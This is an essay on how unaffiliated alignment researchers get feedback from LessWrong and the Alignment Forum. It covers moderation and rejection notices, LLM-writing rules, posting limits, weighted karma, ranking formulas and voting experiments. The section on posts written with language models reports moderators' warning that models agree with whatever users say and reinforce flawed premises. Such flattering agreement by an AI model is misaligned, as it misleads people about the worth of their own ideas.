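# Forum comments, karma and annual reviews as feedback for alignment researchers without a supervisor

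## What researchers without a supervisor need from a public forum

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue the aims people intend for them. Some of it is mathematics about idealised agents, some is experiments on trained models, and some is argument about which problems will matter as systems grow more powerful. Many alignment researchers work for companies, universities and non-profit institutes, where a manager, professor or colleague usually sees their work before the public does.

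An unaffiliated researcher does alignment research without an employer, university or supervisor who checks the work. John Wentworth described working this way in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He was 29, set his own agenda and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. He had left a data science job in late 2018 and won his first grant about a year later. Several of his grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which he thought was the best grantmaker for this kind of work. An application took him about a day to write, and a decision typically came within about a month. He published most of his results on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

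Wentworth thought the field suited people like him because it has no shared framework yet. He compared it to optics before Newton, when every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. An author in such a field can make a mistake in a proof, but can also spend a year on a question that was never worth asking, and has no textbook to help choose the question. Public writing can also help researchers get funding. Relaying the view of one of the fund's managers, Wentworth listed three ways to get a grant: an application that clearly shows an understanding of the problem, a reference from someone the managers trust, or visible online writing that shows the same understanding. He expected newcomers to rely mainly on online writing. A LessWrong post may therefore be both a request for criticism and part of a case for funding, which gives an author who needs the money some reason to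 hide doubts that would invite criticism.

In *Some advice on independent research*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) wrote that institutions often want to hire people who have the skills to do good research alone, and that people without those skills will probably not do it well alone. He was then a doctoral student who had done independent research on the side for about a year. He allowed for many exceptions, including researchers whose agenda no existing group pursues, people who want to live in a particular place, and good candidates for whom there are too few jobs. Even so, his argument implies that many of those working without a supervisor are at the stage where they would gain most from one.

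### The two sites and the path of a post

LessWrong is a public discussion site where anyone may submit posts, subject to moderation. Its team describes it as a community for improving reasoning and decision-making, and alignment is one of several subjects discussed there. In 2018 the same team launched the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research where only members can post directly. It had between 50 and 100 members in 2021, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* Members' posts there also appear on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum.

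The founders had feedback in mind from the start. In the same FAQ, they argued that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to organise discussion, but that a well-designed forum could now do better by offering immediate publication and a "distributed rating of quality", which they equated with peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says the field habitually publishes its own work because the research moves faster than peer-reviewed publications can, and because people who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers at all.

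Hobbhahn's essay on independent research appeared on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, dated 8 November 2022. An author who is not a member of the Alignment Forum can post on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or submit to the Alignment Forum directly. According to the FAQ, authors who submit directly will get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the post is rejected. The post is on LessWrong in the meantime.

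Readers then vote on the post, and the weighted sum of their votes is its karma. A user's karma is the running total they have received. A strong vote counts for more than a normal one, and the difference grows with the voter's own karma. On the stored copy of the page, Hobbhahn's essay has 56 karma on LessWrong and 22 on the Alignment Forum, which keeps a separate count.

It also has five comments. (Readers can give a comment an agreement vote, separate from their vote on its quality.) One commenter seconded the advice about learning skills first. Another said they had worked independently because few organisations would hire someone who did not want to move. A third suggested further reading, and a fourth reported that the invitation links to a chat group no longer worked. Hobbhahn replied that he had updated the link, the only change to the essay recorded in the thread. Advice gives readers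 less to refute than a proof does, so this example shows how commenting ordinarily goes but little about how well it catches errors.

The last stage, the annual review, may come much later. In it, LessWrong users nominate, review and vote on posts at least a year old. The voting results for posts from 2021 came out on 1 February 2023 and link to Wentworth's guide.

### What a supervisor supplies

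Most obviously, researchers without a supervisor need commenters to find errors in their work. In *My most common advice for junior researchers*, Lawrence Chan (2026) wrote that he most often tells junior collaborators to do quick sanity checks, such as whether the data has an obvious source of bias, whether the experiment used the wrong prompt, or whether the theorem makes a nontrivial claim. He admitted working on a project in which the model's reasoning was switched off by accident. For theoretical work, he recommends trying small concrete examples, such as using three points to test a claim that a measure of similarity is a distance. These checks take minutes, and in his experience they could often have saved researchers days or weeks.

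A supervisor also judges a project's direction. Hobbhahn advised people working alone to write two or three pages about their project before starting and to ask someone more senior whether it is worthwhile and feasible for one independent person. Later, a supervisor may urge a student to drop a project that isn't working, a decision an unaffiliated researcher has to make alone. Hobbhahn described how he guessed unsupervised projects usually go, though he gave no count. A funder approves a plausible proposal, early progress gives way to obstacles, the researcher narrows the question and then narrows it again, and the grant runs out. The researcher publishes the unfinished result, receives some praise for the effort and moves on dissatisfied. That praise comes too late to change the project and concerns the effort more than the decisions that led to the result.

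Researchers without a supervisor also need to know what others have already done. Wentworth quoted Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, as saying that most people who try to go where nobody has gone end up going in the most obvious direction, which everyone else has tried. Jozdien, commenting under Hobbhahn's essay, remembered attempting something entirely original without the background to know what would count as new. Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI governance have much the same problem. A commenter under *So you want to contribute to AI governance research* had abandoned a project while still preparing it because another paper left too little room for a distinct contribution. The commenter added that, without mentorship, it was hard to tell whether the question was right, the methods suitable or the result useful.

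People working alone also lose casual feedback, such as a question over lunch or a colleague's frown at a whiteboard. *Free workspace for EA researchers in London*, a proposal addressed to researchers in the effective altruism movement, listed chance conversation, discussion and mentorship among the things a shared room would give back to independent researchers. Researchers get this kind of feedback before they have anything to publish, and nobody has to write it up.

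Some of the loss may be easy to repair. In *The leaky AI safety pipeline* (2026), an independent researcher describes spending eight months on a first workshop paper with one collaborator. Earlier attempts to work alone had been "hugely detrimental", and language models had reinforced flawed premises and wasted time. The researcher estimated that explaining one's thinking to an invested collaborator gives about 80% of the calibration that a mentor would. This is one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, unaffiliated researchers need someone who cares enough to follow their work closely more often than they need an expert, and a forum does not assign anyone to that role.

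### Five tests for a useful correction

A useful correction is feedback that leads an author to fix a real error or drop a poor direction, in time to matter. Feedback has to pass five tests to count as one:

1. It reaches the author.
2. It comes from someone competent to judge the point.
3. It is specific enough to act on.
4. It arrives while the author can still act on it.
5. It leads to a change that proves right.

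Feedback can easily fall short. Suppose an unaffiliated researcher posts a proof about an AI system that asks a human for permission before taking a risky action. Training alters the system in small steps, and an overseer measures each change. According to the researcher's lemma, if no single step changes the behaviour by more than ε, then *n* steps together change it by no more than *n*ε. The overseer would then never need to compare the system with its original version.

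To measure change, the author uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a yes-or-no choice with probability *p* before and *q* after, it is

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose the system asks permission half the time at first, a quarter of the time after one step, and a tenth of the time after two. The divergences for the two steps are about 0.144 and 0.092. With ε = 0.144, the lemma caps the total change at 0.288, but the divergence between the first and last behaviour is about 0.511. The lemma is false because this divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Chan uses the same divergence as his example of something that looks like a distance but is not one.

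A reader might notice the problem, mean to write about it and never do so, in which case the feedback fails the first test. This happens to real posts. In a comment on *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*, a reader admitted putting off a paper full of dense notation until they forgot about it. Twenty upvotes would reach the author but wouldn't identify any step of the proof, and a comment that the mathematics "seems off" would be little better. A specific, prompt comment could still make the post worse if the commenter wrongly insisted that the divergence can be negative and the author added a needless assumption to satisfy them.

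A fifth reader posts the three probabilities above two days after publication. The author switches to total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no choice is the difference between the two probabilities. The steps measure 0.25 and 0.15, the total is 0.40, and the lemma holds. That comment passes all five tests. If the same reader had written it in an annual review, after the author had built two more posts on the broken lemma, it would have been just as true but saved much less work. Feedback can also come too soon. Hobbhahn warned that people who circulate an idea before developing it may get only feedback they could have given themselves.

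The reader with the three probabilities supplied a check of details, which is a comment on whether the work's proofs, experiments or steps of argument hold. The comment didn't address whether any real overseer would want such a bound. That would take a judgement of importance, which is a comment on whether the work was worth doing at all. The commenter's competence matters more for judgements of importance, because the author can verify a counterexample with a pocket calculator, whoever sent it. If a stranger says the whole project is pointless, the author can't check that by calculation and must rely largely on the stranger's reasons and track record. Judging those takes some of the experience that a supervisor would have supplied.

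### Two views of what publishing achieves

Optimists see publishing as a quick way to discard bad ideas. A public post exposes an idea to hundreds of people who know different things, and any of them may spot in an afternoon a flaw that the author could have missed for months. Being wrong in public is unpleasant, but the comments are there to find errors. The AI Alignment Forum's FAQ tells newcomers to write up their thoughts and share them on LessWrong to get feedback. *Research without permission* (2025), a newcomer's account of posting ideas on LessWrong and in AI chat groups, reports that strangers challenged her thoughtfully and specifically, which she valued because they had no reason to spare her feelings. Her account is good evidence that someone without a reputation can get specific criticism, but it doesn't establish that the criticism was correct.

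The other view is that nobody should count on a forum for feedback, and Adam Shimi came close to it in a short post on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that he got no feedback on what he published there "99% of the time", whereas a draft shared directly as an online document always brought some useful remarks. The percentage is a figure of speech, but he resolved to post nothing until he had collected all the comments he could ask for. Wentworth, despite his enthusiasm, agreed that many experienced researchers ignore most posts they do not find promising, partly because explaining a problem is hard work and partly because there are too many posts to read. He thought they were much more likely to respond to a direct request. *No, you need to write clearer*, a post for people in alignment, describes LessWrong as generally seen as better suited to fuller write-ups than to rapid feedback, and suggests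 chat servers and short informal posts for authors who want timely comments. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* recommends submitting to an academic workshop instead, because even a rejection comes with detailed technical remarks from people who know the area.

Much of this disagreement is about how often good comments come. The doubters don't deny that a good comment can expose a bad idea, but they doubt that an author will get one. This matters more for researchers without contacts, who often can only post publicly, than for those who can reasonably choose to send a draft to five colleagues instead. Shimi recognized this and felt bad about his policy because a newcomer could not use it.

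## Getting a first post accepted and seen

LessWrong's moderators check every new user's first post or comment before it goes live, so a newcomer with no colleagues to ask needs their approval before other users can offer criticism. In the site's earlier years, moderators often let weak first submissions through, perhaps with a downvote, and left the rest to users. In *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), the team announced that it had begun rejecting some of these submissions, usually with an explanation, and listing them publicly so that anyone could check its judgement.

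The team thought this should make newcomers less afraid to post. A rejected author gets quick feedback from one moderator, whereas many people may downvote a bad post that goes live. The team also advised keeping a first post short, so that nobody writes thousands of words only to hear about one serious problem.

### What a rejection tells the author

Moderators use a checklist of problems and send the author a prepared paragraph for each one they tick. In 2023 the list covered introductory or low-quality writing about AI, failure to address earlier discussion, a weak grasp of the site's reasoning norms, an unclear opening, muddled reasoning, articles copied from a blog meant for a different audience, and needless offence. Moderators often added their own message or sent one instead of the prepared text.

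Some of these paragraphs give an author something to act on. An author told that the opening doesn't explain the point of the post, for example, can rewrite the opening. The paragraph about earlier discussion addresses a real problem for people working alone, who often don't know what others have tried. But its standard wording recommends searching the site or asking in an open thread, and doesn't identify the work the author missed. The paragraph on muddled reasoning is the least useful. It lists several possible faults, from unjustified premises to conclusions that don't follow, and leaves the author to guess which one the moderator saw. If the researcher with the false lemma about small training steps had submitted it as a first post, a moderator could have correctly selected this paragraph, and the researcher would still not know that the divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

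Moderators have little time to give more specific feedback. Shortly before the public list opened, one of them estimated that the team was rejecting about nine comments a day and a few posts, while only two or three comments a day from newer users met the standard. The moderator said the team would ideally give each person a lot of guidance but couldn't. In a later standard notice for posts about AI, the team says it receives many such essays every day and can't review them all thoroughly, so an author who gets the notice can't assume that anyone followed the whole argument.

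Authors can contest a decision by messaging the team, raising it in the monthly open thread or writing a post about moderation, but that doesn't always help. *Issue with AI alignment*, a newcomer's post on the neighbouring Effective Altruism Forum, describes how LessWrong turned its author away and how attempts through several channels brought no usable explanation. A personal blog was no substitute, because the author was posting to get feedback. They were willing to hear that their ideas were crazy if someone explained why at a level they could follow. This is one side of a dispute and doesn't show that the moderators were wrong about the post, but it does show that an author can leave the process with no better idea of what to fix.

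The standard may also deter some people from submitting at all. LessWrong's message to new users compares a first post to a university application. One user objected that they would react by over-polishing the post or discarding several ideas until they were nearly sure of one. Another replied that an orchestra doesn't owe anything to a musician who is too timid to audition. The moderator who drafted the message shared some of the first user's worry, because the people who read such warnings most carefully may be the ones whose posts would have been fine. After a week the moderator had seen no obvious drop in submissions, although nobody could tell from the total who had decided not to submit.

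### Posts written with language models

Polished prose used to be weak evidence that an author had put some thought into a post. Language models have made that evidence weaker, and LessWrong has responded with two sets of rules. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) asked authors who used a model to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. It also asked them to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The LessWrong team later conceded that the style rule had worked as a ban, which it enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

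*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* set out more explicit rules in March 2026. Moderators described them as more permissive than the old ones, although the team now enforces them more strictly. Any text a model wrote or substantially revised must go into a labelled block or a collapsible section, even if a person edited it afterwards. Authors may use models freely to find facts, develop arguments, write code or suggest light edits. Software scores the text outside the blocks for signs of machine writing, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. The team lowered that threshold and extended automatic rejection to established users. Moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that consists mostly of model output, even if it is all labelled.

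The team's main argument about model-written text was that readers treat a post as testimony and want to know what the author believes and why. An author asked to defend a sentence may discover that a model wrote it and that they don't agree with it. A commenter who refutes that sentence has wasted effort on a claim nobody held. One moderator wanted a stricter presentation, with model text set apart like a quotation, and cared more that authors implicitly vouch that what they post is worth reading.

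Neel Nanda, who works on understanding the internals of AI models, objected that the rules as written would catch several of his popular posts. He dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong administrator, replied that light editing of a dictated transcript was fine, and placed the limit somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Another moderator reported that the detector had scored all four of Nanda's posts at zero. Habryka also said that authors could ask the team to rule on a borderline post before publishing it.

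When the filter flags a newcomer's post, the newcomer usually gets a standard notice. The notice on *Is Intelligence a Process Rather Than an Entity?*, an essay arguing that intelligence emerges from connections, gives "LLM-generated content" as the reason and links to a fuller explanation. The author learns how the prose looked to the moderators but not whether the argument holds.

The longer notice contains the site's advice to people who believe a model has helped them make a breakthrough. It appears, for example, on BJ3383's rejected chemistry post, *A revisit to Redox/Hydrolysis*. Moderators warn that models tend to agree with whatever a user tells them and can't evaluate it well. People who developed their ideas about philosophy, physics or AI in long conversations with a model, and whose posts LessWrong has rejected, will most likely not get approval on those subjects. The moderators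 suggest reading the site's introductory essays and trying a much narrower topic.

The warning that flagged authors receive may be the most valuable thing a moderator could tell some of them, because it concerns the source of their confidence. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* was written by an independent researcher who had learned from experience that models reinforced flawed premises. But every flagged author gets the same warning, and it doesn't identify any specific error in the post. Authors who wrote every word themselves must message the team to convince it that they are real people, and the post may still be rejected.

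It is hard to establish how often this happens. In early 2026 a critic of the planned rules searched the public log and counted about 12 manual rejections for model writing in the previous six months. The critic also counted 507 accepted posts in February. Software had made the great majority of rejections for model writing, so the 12 can't be used to calculate a rejection rate. Nobody in the exchange estimated how many of the automatic decisions were mistaken.

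The same critic thought the rules would drive away people experimenting with automated alignment research, who would have to produce good work and then persuade readers to look inside a box associated with bad work. A moderator answered that models could not yet save enough effort on such research to make up for the time an expert would spend checking it, and asked the critic to read the rejected posts before calling for a looser rule. That claim about models dates from early 2026 and may soon be outdated. The Effective Altruism Forum chose a milder remedy in July 2026. Its moderators had found that some authors disclosed trivial uses of AI while others claimed to have carefully edited posts that they had mostly generated, so they began labelling posts automatically based on a detector's score.

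### Posting limits and downvotes without reasons

After approval, a user's karma still affects how often they can post and comment. Under the limits in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, dated 25 January 2025 and still on the site in August 2026, users with less than 5 karma can write three comments a day and two posts a week. At −1 or below, they can write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Stricter limits depend on the votes on a user's last 20 posts and comments and on how many different people downvoted them. Users must wait four weeks between posts if their total karma is negative and they have lost 60 karma over those 20 items, with at least five people downvoting.

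The two basic limits also cover comments on the author's own posts. If a newcomer's first post attracts five objections in a day, the author can answer only three of them that day, or one if early votes push their total karma below zero. This slows the discussion when the author is most likely to learn from it. The team compared the limit for negative karma to a spam filter and apologised in advance to newcomers who posted in good faith and got caught.

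Users who reach a limit see a message about the restriction, along with the team's general advice to write a clear introduction, make predictions, be brief, and ask questions in an open thread if their posts about AI keep losing karma. In the team's experience, most people who complain about downvotes have argued badly or repeated old debates without adding anything. The team accepted that votes sometimes punish unpopular views, but doubted that this was the usual explanation.

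Technical work is a harder case. One user who had hit a limit described making a correct factual claim that readers downvoted because they didn't know enough to recognise it. The moderator who designed the limits wrote that some cranks also make technical-sounding points, that too many of them will drive away people doing real work, and that no simple rule separates the two groups. The moderator also conceded that counting separate downvoters gave less protection than intended. Prolific users accumulate a few downvoters even when most readers like what they write, and then a single strong downvote can trigger the limit. The user found the limit gone after complaining. Readers could easily downvote a correct but unfamiliar alignment result for the same reason, and a newcomer would have less standing to complain.

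Authors can sometimes find out why a post was downvoted by asking. In November 2023 a user whose recent posts had negative karma offered $1,000 for the most helpful explanation, and $100 each for the next three. More than a dozen people replied. Several had read the user's proposal to control GPT-4 by adding special tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for different reactions. One explained that a model attaches no meaning to a token that never appeared in its training data, so adding one does not provide a way to control the model. Others said that the user's theory of ethics, which borrowed its form from physics, claimed far too much and cited no earlier work. Someone also said that five posts in five hours was too many.

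The replies did not all agree. One respondent put the votes down to bad luck, and another had upvoted one of the unpopular posts for being short and on topic. The author paid the prizes within about a day, moved to a shorter format and published a research agenda, but did not give way on the tokens and said that a contractor was already building a prototype. Offering prizes brought specific, prompt criticism from several people, and the recorded changes were mostly to presentation. Few newcomers could afford to offer such prizes regularly.

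In September 2025 another author complained that a reader could dismiss hours of work after ten seconds' thought and one click. The author proposed adding a quick second signal, such as a "difficult to parse" button or a link to an earlier post with the same idea. A commenter replied that readers owe nobody their attention and reward value, not effort, but also explained that the post discussed its recommendation before stating it. The author then moved the recommendation to the top. This useful correction depended on one reader's generosity. A click on the proposed button would have shown the author that the post was hard to follow, but not that the recommendation was in the wrong place.

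### Membership of the Alignment Forum

Promotion to the Alignment Forum makes a post visible to the specialists whose opinions a newcomer most wants. Only members can promote a post, and the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* says membership will not grow quickly. It describes members as researchers at established institutions and their collaborators, and directs people without such connections to LessWrong.

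A researcher who studied the transparency of AI models found this system baffling. The researcher had applied for membership and expected an answer, but the moderators kept the form on file and did not reply. In a public exchange on LessWrong, the researcher asked for acceptance rates or examples of a sufficient track record, and warned that a body relying so heavily on trust could look like an old boys' club. The researcher thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Alignment Forum.

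The moderator replied that a member acts more like a curator or journal editor, choosing what others will see, and that membership had little to do with permission to publish. The team invites only people with a long record of work it considers good. The moderator argued that this restriction provided nearly all of the forum's benefit to the researchers who read it, because they could count on finding little noise there. Everyone else could post on LessWrong, where the same researchers might read and promote their work. The moderator therefore thought that submitting to a journal should be compared with posting on LessWrong, which was far easier.

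The researcher asked whether their record was good enough. The team had considered it and decided it was not, without more highly relevant papers or excellent references. The moderator added that the team might have a blind spot about transparency research and could later feel silly about the decision. Few rejected authors get such a candid, specific answer, but it took a public complaint to get it, and it was more about the team's threshold than about any flaw in the research.

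They also disagreed about whether outsiders should get reasons when nobody promotes their posts. The researcher disliked having to post and wait. The moderator estimated that explaining every decision would occupy two or three people full-time, and expected that bare rejections would anger authors more than silence did. As a compromise, the moderator suggested that authors wait a day and then message the team, which would give a straight answer within another 24 hours. Only one or two people a month were asking at the time, and the team could have handled ten times as many. The forum changed its arrangements for outsiders in August 2021, and it now promises in its FAQ to give rejected authors at least a sentence of explanation. One sentence can be enough to identify a broken step in a proof, but an author told only that the post is not relevant enough still needs someone to read the proof.

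## How karma is calculated and how much it tells an author

Karma is usually the first feedback an author gets on a post. Readers click an arrow once to cast a normal vote and hold it down to cast a strong one.

A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth between 1 and 16 points, on a scale documented by jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, and others:

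| Voter's karma, at least | Strong vote | Voter's karma, at least | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

The *vote strength* page on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, listed the same values in November 2025. LessWrong capped a normal vote at 2 points in February 2020, though some older descriptions say it can be worth 3.

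The scale rises quickly at first and then flattens. A user with 500,000 karma has 500 times as much as a user with 1,000, but their strong vote is worth less than three times as much. A user with less than 10 karma can't express strong approval, because their normal and strong votes are both worth 1 point.

### What the total leaves out

Suppose two researchers each publish a post. Twelve new users give the first post a normal upvote worth 1 point each, for a total of 12. The second post gets a strong upvote worth 9 points from a user with 10,000 karma and normal upvotes worth 2 points each from two users with 1,000 karma, for a total of 13. The scores are nearly equal, although the first post pleased twelve newcomers and the second pleased three established users, one of them very much.

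The second author might reasonably feel more encouraged, but shouldn't assume that an expert has approved the work, because users earn karma on every subject the site covers. Someone with 10,000 karma may have earned it by proving theorems about AI systems or by writing popular essays about productivity.

Authors can partly tell these cases apart by hovering over the score to see the number of votes. The first post would show 12 votes and the second 3. The count also helps authors notice disagreement. If every vote is worth 1 point, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same karma as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes, but 80 votes instead of 20.

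Weighting makes the count harder to interpret, because different combinations of votes can leave the author looking at the same karma and number of votes. A post with 13 karma from five votes could have received one 9-point upvote and four 1-point upvotes, which would mean all five voters liked it. It could also have received upvotes of 9, 9 and 1 and downvotes of 5 and 1, which would mean two voters objected, one of them strongly.

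The LessWrong team chooses not to publish separate totals for upvotes and downvotes. During the first trial of strong votes, one participant recalled that the old site's percentages had made them defensive, because a few unexplained downvotes on a good comment made them look for enemies. Hiding the totals may well make the site more pleasant, but an author without a supervisor would want to know about thirty downvotes, which would be a good reason to ask what was wrong.

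An author can learn more about who voted from the separate score on the Alignment Forum. According to LessWrong's FAQ, when a user who can vote on Alignment Forum content votes on a shared post, the vote changes both scores. Hobbhahn's essay on independent research has karma on both sites, so it won some approval from the smaller group of users who can vote on Alignment Forum content. A post that nobody has promoted to the Alignment Forum doesn't get this second score.

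It is also hard for a researcher to compare a new post's karma with that of a classic from years ago. The Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on LessWrong's software, introduced strong votes and extra voting power in late 2018. A commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy in the EA Forum over time* believed that the forum never re-weighted earlier votes, and often saw old comments with 13 karma from 13 votes. The forum also had fewer readers in those years.

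Karma also doesn't adjust for how many people opened the post. Twelve upvotes would be an excellent response from 40 readers but a poor one from 2,000. A user commenting on LessWrong's FAQ proposed ranking comments by upvotes per page view since the comment appeared, with constants added to stabilize the earliest ratios. That would separate quality from exposure better than a running total does.

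### How karma and age set a post's place

Exposure depends heavily on the front page. LessWrong's Latest Posts list balances karma against age, and the FAQ says it uses the same formula as Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives that formula as

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties.

LessWrong uses karma where Hacker News uses votes. The exponents are those Hacker News used in 2013. LessWrong may have set its own, so the following figures only illustrate how such a formula behaves.

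Because the exponent on age is larger than the exponent on votes, every post eventually sinks. Without penalties, a four-hour-old post with 20 karma scores about 0.42 and a day-old post with 100 karma scores about 0.11, so the newer post ranks higher with a fifth of the karma. If it gains no more votes, its score will fall by about 93% by the time it is a day old.

A single vote can therefore matter a great deal early on. If a user with 10,000 karma strongly upvotes a post with 3 karma, the post's karma rises to 12 and its ranking score almost quadruples. If the same user strongly downvotes a post with 10 karma, its karma falls to 1 and its ranking score to zero. The author learns nothing specific about the work from either vote, but either may determine whether someone who could comment on it sees it.

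In *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, the LessWrong team announced that half of the default list for logged-in users would come from the Latest Posts ranking, which uses karma and age, and half from a recommendation engine. Users can still switch to a list of only the latest posts. The team wanted to stop the front page from directing nearly all attention to posts from the past week or two, because much of the site's best writing is older.

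The recommendation engine learns from what people click, whether they scroll to the comments, and how they vote. In early tests it raised the click rate on posts by 20–30%, mostly by showing titles that worked as clickbait. Votes didn't solve the problem, because they were rare and went to clickbait at least as often as to newer posts. The team then required that half of the recommendations be more than a year old and that only a fifth be less than 30 days old.

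For an unaffiliated researcher, this means less space for new posts but some chance of attracting readers years later. Those readers may not change the score much, since the team found that people vote far less on older posts. A post that was neglected at first could later gain many readers while its karma stays roughly where it was after the first week.

LessWrong's Recent Discussion section lists posts by the time of their latest comments, regardless of karma, so a single reply can bring an old post back to readers' attention. *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* describes a replacement the team has tested, which mixes comments, recent posts and recommendations. One tester preferred the old list because its comments were fresh, so a reply was more likely to get an answer. The tester also found it hard to tell from the new feed which discussions were still active.

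### Filters on AI posts

LessWrong readers can also change the ranking for particular subjects. Moderators and a language model label posts with tags such as AI, Rationality and World Modeling, and a reader can hide, reduce or promote each tag. *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* explains that "Reduced" halves a post's karma for ranking and "Promoted" adds 25 points. An alignment post with 12 karma ranks as if it had 6 for a reader who has reduced the AI tag and 37 for one who has promoted it. Readers who have hidden the tag don't see the post in Latest Posts.

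The default settings also rank posts differently by subject. In January 2023 the LessWrong team added 10 points to posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling for everyone who had not chosen their own settings. Under that rule, a Rationality post with 3 karma ranks just above an AI post of the same age with 12.

The team made the change because posts about AI had begun to crowd out other topics. No main tag covered more than 30% of posts in 2021, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), but from April 2022 the front page was often almost entirely about AI. The number of AI posts kept growing, and in August 2026 LessWrong's tag index listed 20,017 posts under AI, 8,043 under World Modeling and 5,966 under Rationality.

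Readers responded to the surge differently. One person without a technical background had hidden the AI tag because the subject caused them severe anxiety, while another visited almost entirely for the AI posts. Because readers can filter this way, the people who vote on an alignment post are disproportionately those who chose to keep seeing such posts. They are probably better informed than the average user, but the author can't tell how many people filtered the post out. Among the readers who remain, some subjects and styles also attract more votes than others.

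### Agreement votes on comments

Agreement votes do not count toward the commenter's karma, so a reader can mark a thoughtful comment as wrong without lowering its author's karma. In July 2022, LessWrong's FAQ still described agreement votes as something of an experiment.

Agreement votes can help an author who isn't sure whether to act on a criticism. For example, if a commenter posts the three probabilities that refute the false lemma about small training steps, and other readers vote to agree, the author has some evidence that those readers also found the counterexample sound. If another commenter raises a mistaken objection, votes to disagree may stop the author from acting on it.

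An agreement score is also a total, so it has most of the same drawbacks as karma. It doesn't distinguish readers who worked through the calculation from readers who found the commenter persuasive. If a comment makes several claims, the score doesn't show which ones readers agree with. Readers can cast agreement votes only on comments, so someone who posts a new proof can't use them to learn whether readers think the proof holds. A reader who admires the post's question but doubts its answer has only one vote on the post to express both opinions.

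### The dispute over weighted votes

According to LessWrong's FAQ, weighted votes give users who have earned the community's trust more influence than new users. A developer who worked on the system defended the weighting by comparing LessWrong with Reddit. When a Reddit post becomes popular, people from outside its section arrive and vote, and the section's highest-rated posts may have little to do with its subject. Weighting limits this effect. If a widely shared link brought 90 new users to an alignment post, ten users with 10,000 karma could match the newcomers' normal votes by casting strong votes.

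This is a good defence if established users are better judges of the post. When the post reports a technical result, they may be better judges only of what LessWrong likes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, critics argued that people with popular views earn more karma, gain more voting power and use it to reward the same views. A commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* was dismayed to learn that insiders could have up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. The mechanism is plausible, but the critics did not measure its effect. It would matter most to unaffiliated researchers whose agendas no established group shares.

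Weighted voting also depends on voters' restraint, since LessWrong doesn't limit how many strong votes they can cast. One critic pointed out that people who suspect others of strong-voting freely have a reason to do the same, and that a few such voters could then make their view look like a consensus. Several high-karma users replied that they had become more cautious as their voting power grew. One had a strong vote worth 10 points and rarely used it on comments, most of which have between 0 and 10 karma. Only a few users described their own habits, though, and people who strong-vote everything had little reason to come forward.

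The restraint also makes scores harder to interpret. A user with a 10-point strong vote who thinks a comment deserves about 5 points has to choose between 2 and 10. An author may therefore get 2 points from an experienced researcher who liked the work a good deal. The developer considered letting people click repeatedly to choose an amount, but found the interface too complicated.

People also disagree about what a vote means. LessWrong's FAQ asks users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. In a discussion of voting habits, a member of the LessWrong team, speaking personally, said that some people follow a principle when they vote, while others upvote opinions they share and downvote those they reject. Some users vote on nearly everything and others hardly vote at all.

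Other users vote to move a post towards the total they think it deserves. One had strongly downvoted a post that they would have upvoted if its karma had been lower. The team member sometimes withdrew an upvote from a joke that had climbed from 5 karma to 70, and saw nothing wrong with this, because votes are supposed to influence what other people see. An objector replied that an author should be able to learn from 10 votes how 10 people felt about the work. When people vote towards a target, someone who thinks a post is good may not vote because the score already looks right, or may even lower it.

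The team member thought the system mostly produced sensible results but was too crude for anyone to read precise meanings into it. That is probably good enough for deciding which posts to put near the top of a page. But an author deciding whether to spend another six months on a project needs to know why people voted, and karma wouldn't show that even if the voting rule were perfectly consistent.

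### Experiments on early votes and downvotes

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on whether existing votes influence later ones, using 101,281 comments submitted to a social news site over five months. The researchers randomly gave 4,049 of the comments an upvote as soon as they appeared and 1,942 a downvote, and left the rest alone as a control group. Because the votes were assigned at random, later differences between the groups could not be due to the comments' quality.

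The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a control comment, and the upvoted comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Downvotes prompted some people to add downvotes but more people to add upvotes, and the final scores were close to those of the control group. The effect of upvotes appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or information technology.

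The site did not order comments by score, so the extra upvote must have worked by changing readers' opinions or their willingness to vote. On LessWrong, an early upvote can also raise the final score by moving a post up the front page, and the first vote may be worth 9 points instead of 1. But LessWrong readers may spend longer on a technical post than people spend on a news comment, and the lack of an effect for some topics is a reason not to apply the 25% figure to LessWrong.

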